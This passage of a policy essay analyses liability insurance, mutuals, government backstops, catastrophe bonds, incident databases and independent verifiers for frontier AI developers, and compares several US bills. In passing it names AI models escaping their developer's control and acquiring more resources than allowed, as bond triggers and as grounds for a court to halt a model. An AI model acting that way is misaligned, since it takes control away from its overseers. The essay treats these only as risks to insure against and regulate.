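Trout would make only a few frontier developers buy liability insurance, and only for specific catastrophes. Each developer would need a policy with a limit of about $2 billion or more. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which insurers normally leave out. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength, and a developer could not use a captive, which is an insurer it owns itself.

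He contrasts this with a broad, shallow mandate, under which many developers and deployers would each need about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete to gain market share and claims data. He expects them to make little effort to assess risk beforehand, because each customer would be small, and to adjust their prices as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and the largest developers would use captive insurers.

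This forecast seems right for frontier developers but may be too pessimistic about deployers. Michigan's insurance rule for petrol stations also applied to many firms but required little coverage, with limits starting at $1 million, and leaks fell once private insurers set the premiums. A similar rule might work for deployers such as cold stores whose alarm circuits an insurer can inspect.

A $2 billion policy has no market price. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit each year, and he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At 10 per cent, the $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about one day of OpenAI's revenue at the uncertain annual rate of $70 billion.

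Paying that premium would not by itself make a model safer. In the earlier example, a developer taking efficient care has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, so the insurer would expect to pay only $10 million a year under this policy. Most of the premium would compensate the insurer for uncertainty and for the capital it had to keep available.

A premium discount could still pay for some prevention. If better safeguards earned 25 per cent off, the $50 million saved would employ 100 engineers at a guessed cost of $500,000 each. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) puts leading developers' spending on safety research and compliance at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, without giving a source. If that is right, $50 million would be a noticeable addition, but it would not cover the $135 million in sales that a week's delay to a major model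 might cost.

A mandate could also reduce precautions. The table shows yearly safety spending in the $10 billion example if the developer has to buy $2 billion of cover.

| Developer | No insurance | Premium blind to safety | Premium tracks safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample assets | $69 million | $58 million | $69 million |
| Assets of $5 billion | $35 million | $35 million | $51 million |

With a flat premium, a rich developer spends less on safety because the insurer bears $2 billion of its loss. The poorer developer still owes $8 billion after the insurer pays, so it loses all its assets with or without insurance and has no reason to cut its safety spending. If the premium tracks safety, the poorer developer has $7 billion at stake instead of $5 billion. The mandate therefore strengthens incentives most for developers that could not pay for their worst accident, but Trout's version applies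 to the leading companies, some of which are now worth about $1 trillion. He suggests that if smaller developers were included, their required cover could depend on their level of activity.

### Who would supply the cover

To address the shortage of cover, Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. Five members each paying $200 million a year would contribute $1 billion annually, so one full claim would use up two years of premiums. The members would have to put in extra capital at the start or promise to pay more after an accident. The mutual could return any surplus to its members or spend it on safety research they could all use, and members could lend it engineers for inspections.

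If the developers refused to form a mutual, the government could make insurers share the risk through a pool called a joint underwriting association. Trout expects this pool to cost more than a mutual and do less to prevent harm, and wants governments to use it as a threat.

An AI disaster could reduce the value of every member of a mutual just when the mutual needed more money from them. Trout also acknowledges a problem under negligence law, where courts often judge a developer's care against normal industry practice. An insurer covering the whole industry might help the worst developers catch up but oppose research that raised the standard for everyone, because a higher standard would expose its members to more claims. Strict liability would remove that motive.

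The ban on captives would give the mutual a stronger power than any discount, because a developer it refused to insure could not operate lawfully. But the developer's competitors would own the mutual. They might refuse to insure a new rival to keep it out of the market, or never refuse one another because each feared being next. A government regulator would probably have to supervise these decisions.

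### Losses too large for private insurers

A $2 billion policy would cover only a small part of a $100 billion disaster. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that the government insure such losses and charge developers a fee for each large training run. If experts thought a run had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. A developer that persuaded the experts it had halved the risk would save $50 million.

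The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay people more for answers that proved more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 30 per cent of respondents put the risk at one in 1,000 but respondents on average expected only 15 per cent to do so, that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

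The fees would then help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing, which sets a project's total funding by taking the square root of each contribution, adding the roots and squaring the sum. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that several developers want, which they tend to underfund when each can copy the others' results. Developers could abuse the formula by agreeing to support one another's projects.

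Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. The survey can reward experts for answering honestly, but it can't make up for what they don't know. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. But a fee based only on computing power would give developers no reason to be more careful, a fault he criticises in nuclear indemnity fees based on a reactor's maximum power. The survey would therefore have to take each developer's safeguards into account.

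Under the plan for catastrophe bonds described by AI Frontiers, investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards the losses. Otherwise investors would get their money back when the bond ended.

The bond's terms must define what counts as a disaster. Using a court award as the trigger would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not match the harm. Under the proposed plan, such an event would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it. A third option is to pay when losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments over blame but makes careful developers share the cost of losses caused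 by careless ones.

AI Frontiers estimates that developers would pay bond investors 10 to 14 per cent of the money at risk each year. Five developers paying $10 million each a year could then support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. The rate would depend partly on an independent safety score. If a better score cut the rate on a developer's $100 million bond from 14 to 10 per cent, the developer would save $4 million a year, which is too little to change a major decision.

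Bonds would also depend on the risk estimates that insurers lack. Trout and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to make a costly risk assessment before issuing one, and that bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover. Investors might demand higher returns because an AI disaster would probably also hurt their technology shares.

### When the government pays

CSIS proposes a scheme modelled on American nuclear insurance, in which the government would pay only after two layers of private money ran out. It describes a first layer of about $500 million in private cover and a second, in the low tens of billions, that the AI industry would fund. Congress would define in advance which failures counted, how large the losses had to be and who could certify them. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme but wait for better data on losses before setting its terms.

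A free government backstop could discourage precautions. For example, a safeguard costing $50 million a year might cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, preventing an average of $100 million of harm a year. If the industry and its insurers pay the first $20 billion of the loss and the government pays the rest, the safeguard saves the industry only $20 million a year, so the industry has no financial reason to buy it. If the government charges the industry for its expected share of the loss, the safeguard also cuts that charge from $160 million to $80 million a year. The industry then saves $100 million a year in total, which is more than the safeguard costs.

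A developer with only $20 billion would ignore the remaining $80 billion of a $100 billion loss even without a free government backstop. But for a developer worth $1 trillion, the backstop would remove a loss that it could probably have paid itself. The government could avoid this by compensating victims quickly and then recovering the money from the developer.

A charge encourages safety spending only if it varies with safety. Trout cites the American oil spill fund as an example to avoid, because it collects a fixed tax on each barrel however careful the company is. Trout and colleagues argue that the federal terrorism insurance scheme also works as a subsidy, and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. They suggest that a government backing AI insurance could demand security measures in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities,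 which no private tester could produce.

### Better records of incidents

CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to run an incident database with two tracks. Companies would voluntarily report ordinary failures in exchange for confidentiality and some legal protection, as pilots do. A new law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Insurers could use the combined data to estimate how often different uses of AI fail.

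CSIS says the voluntary track needs no legislation, but protecting developers who report may be hard without it. NIST has no penalties to waive, unlike the aviation regulator, and AI developers fear lawsuits most. CSIS acknowledges elsewhere that legislation could stop plaintiffs from obtaining the reports. This would encourage candour, but might also keep evidence from injured people unless they could still get the underlying logs.

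Trout and colleagues also want insurers to build a shared database from their own claims and public reports. It would record the model involved, the estimated loss, the cause and any technical evidence. American law already lets insurers pool claims data, but many have kept theirs private in the hope of pricing better than their rivals. Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too quickly for that advantage to last. They may be right, but an insurer that shares its data first still helps its rivals and gets no data in return until they share theirs. Reinsurers could help by making participation a condition of their support.

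CSIS also proposes a deadline for insurers to declare whether each policy covers AI losses. In 2019, the insurance market Lloyd's ordered its members to do the same for cyberattacks. The deadline would end silent cover. Some businesses would discover that they had no insurance for AI, but they could then buy cover or add safeguards before an accident.

### Who should choose the verifiers

Insurers and regulators could also rely on independent verifiers, government-licensed private organisations that would inspect a developer's safety measures. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire them. Connecticut has approved a voluntary pilot, due to begin in July 2027, in which a verifier's approval could help a company defend itself in court.

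In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that developers would choose and pay the verifiers. A strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one, as happened with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Governments could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but they would need technical expertise to do so, and their lack of it was the reason for using private verifiers.

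CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio proposals forbid verifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they inspect. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the verifier model, sponsored the CSIS paper. These safeguards would help, but they don't answer Weil's main point, because a verifier whose staff own no shares in a developer still wants that developer to hire it again.

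Weil proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance and letting the insurers choose the verifiers. An insurer that accepted a careless inspection would have to pay the resulting claims, which would give the verifier a better reason to be accurate about ordinary losses. The insurer would also reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights.

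Weil concedes that insurance does not work for the largest disasters, because an insurer that could lose at most $2 billion has little more reason than a paid auditor to distinguish a $10 billion risk from a $100 billion one. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of extreme risks. He also argues that the same security and monitoring often prevent both ordinary and extreme accidents. The attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support, since it involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment.

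A regulator could also assign verifiers and collect their fees from developers. That would remove the developer's choice of verifier without requiring an insurer willing to provide billions of dollars of cover.

### Safety rules or insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff would have governments require tests, audits and incident reports directly, because cyber insurers did little to improve security on their own. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, makes the more basic argument that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume money can make up for harm afterwards, which is not true of a disaster that threatens humanity. The article therefore calls for licensing and independent tests before release. The argument is convincing for harm on that scale, because premiums and payouts cannot replace the power to stop a release.

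Weil and Arnold see advantages in liability, especially for extreme risks, because the best precautions against them are still uncertain. A detailed rule requires lawmakers to know early which precautions work, while liability lets the company choose its precautions and makes it pay in proportion to the harm. Weil accepts that liability gives a developer too little reason to take care when the harm is far more than it could ever pay. The uncertainty is still a good reason to avoid detailed rules that may soon be out of date, but it is a weaker argument for insurance, because an insurer also has to know which precautions work before it can reward them.

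Trout accepts that private regulation might crowd out public regulation and leave governments with less expertise, but replies that the two can also support each other. The threat of government action can keep private inspectors strict, and insurers sometimes help develop a safety measure and then lobby for a law requiring it, as they did with airbags. Governments could set a minimum standard for releasing a model, and insurers could offer better terms to developers that exceeded it.

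Combining liability with a minimum safety standard works less well if meeting the standard protects a developer from lawsuits. Weil and Arnold warn that such a safe harbour would greatly reduce the developer's incentive to take precautions that the law does not require. Insurers would also expect fewer claims, so they would have less reason to offer better terms for those precautions.

Most recent activity in Washington concerns direct rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. If victims could sue over a breach of that duty, insurers would have more liability to cover. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which could lead to disputes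 over who pays.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator next time. A judge could halt a model that was likely to soon kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

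On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Neither CNA nor the law firm mentions an insurance requirement in it. The FRONTIER Act doesn't link its verifiers to insurance, although Weil says an amendment could do so. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on incident reporting. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on the subject and have developers report major incidents to the Department of Commerce instead. Insurers would benefit only if the department shared what it learned.
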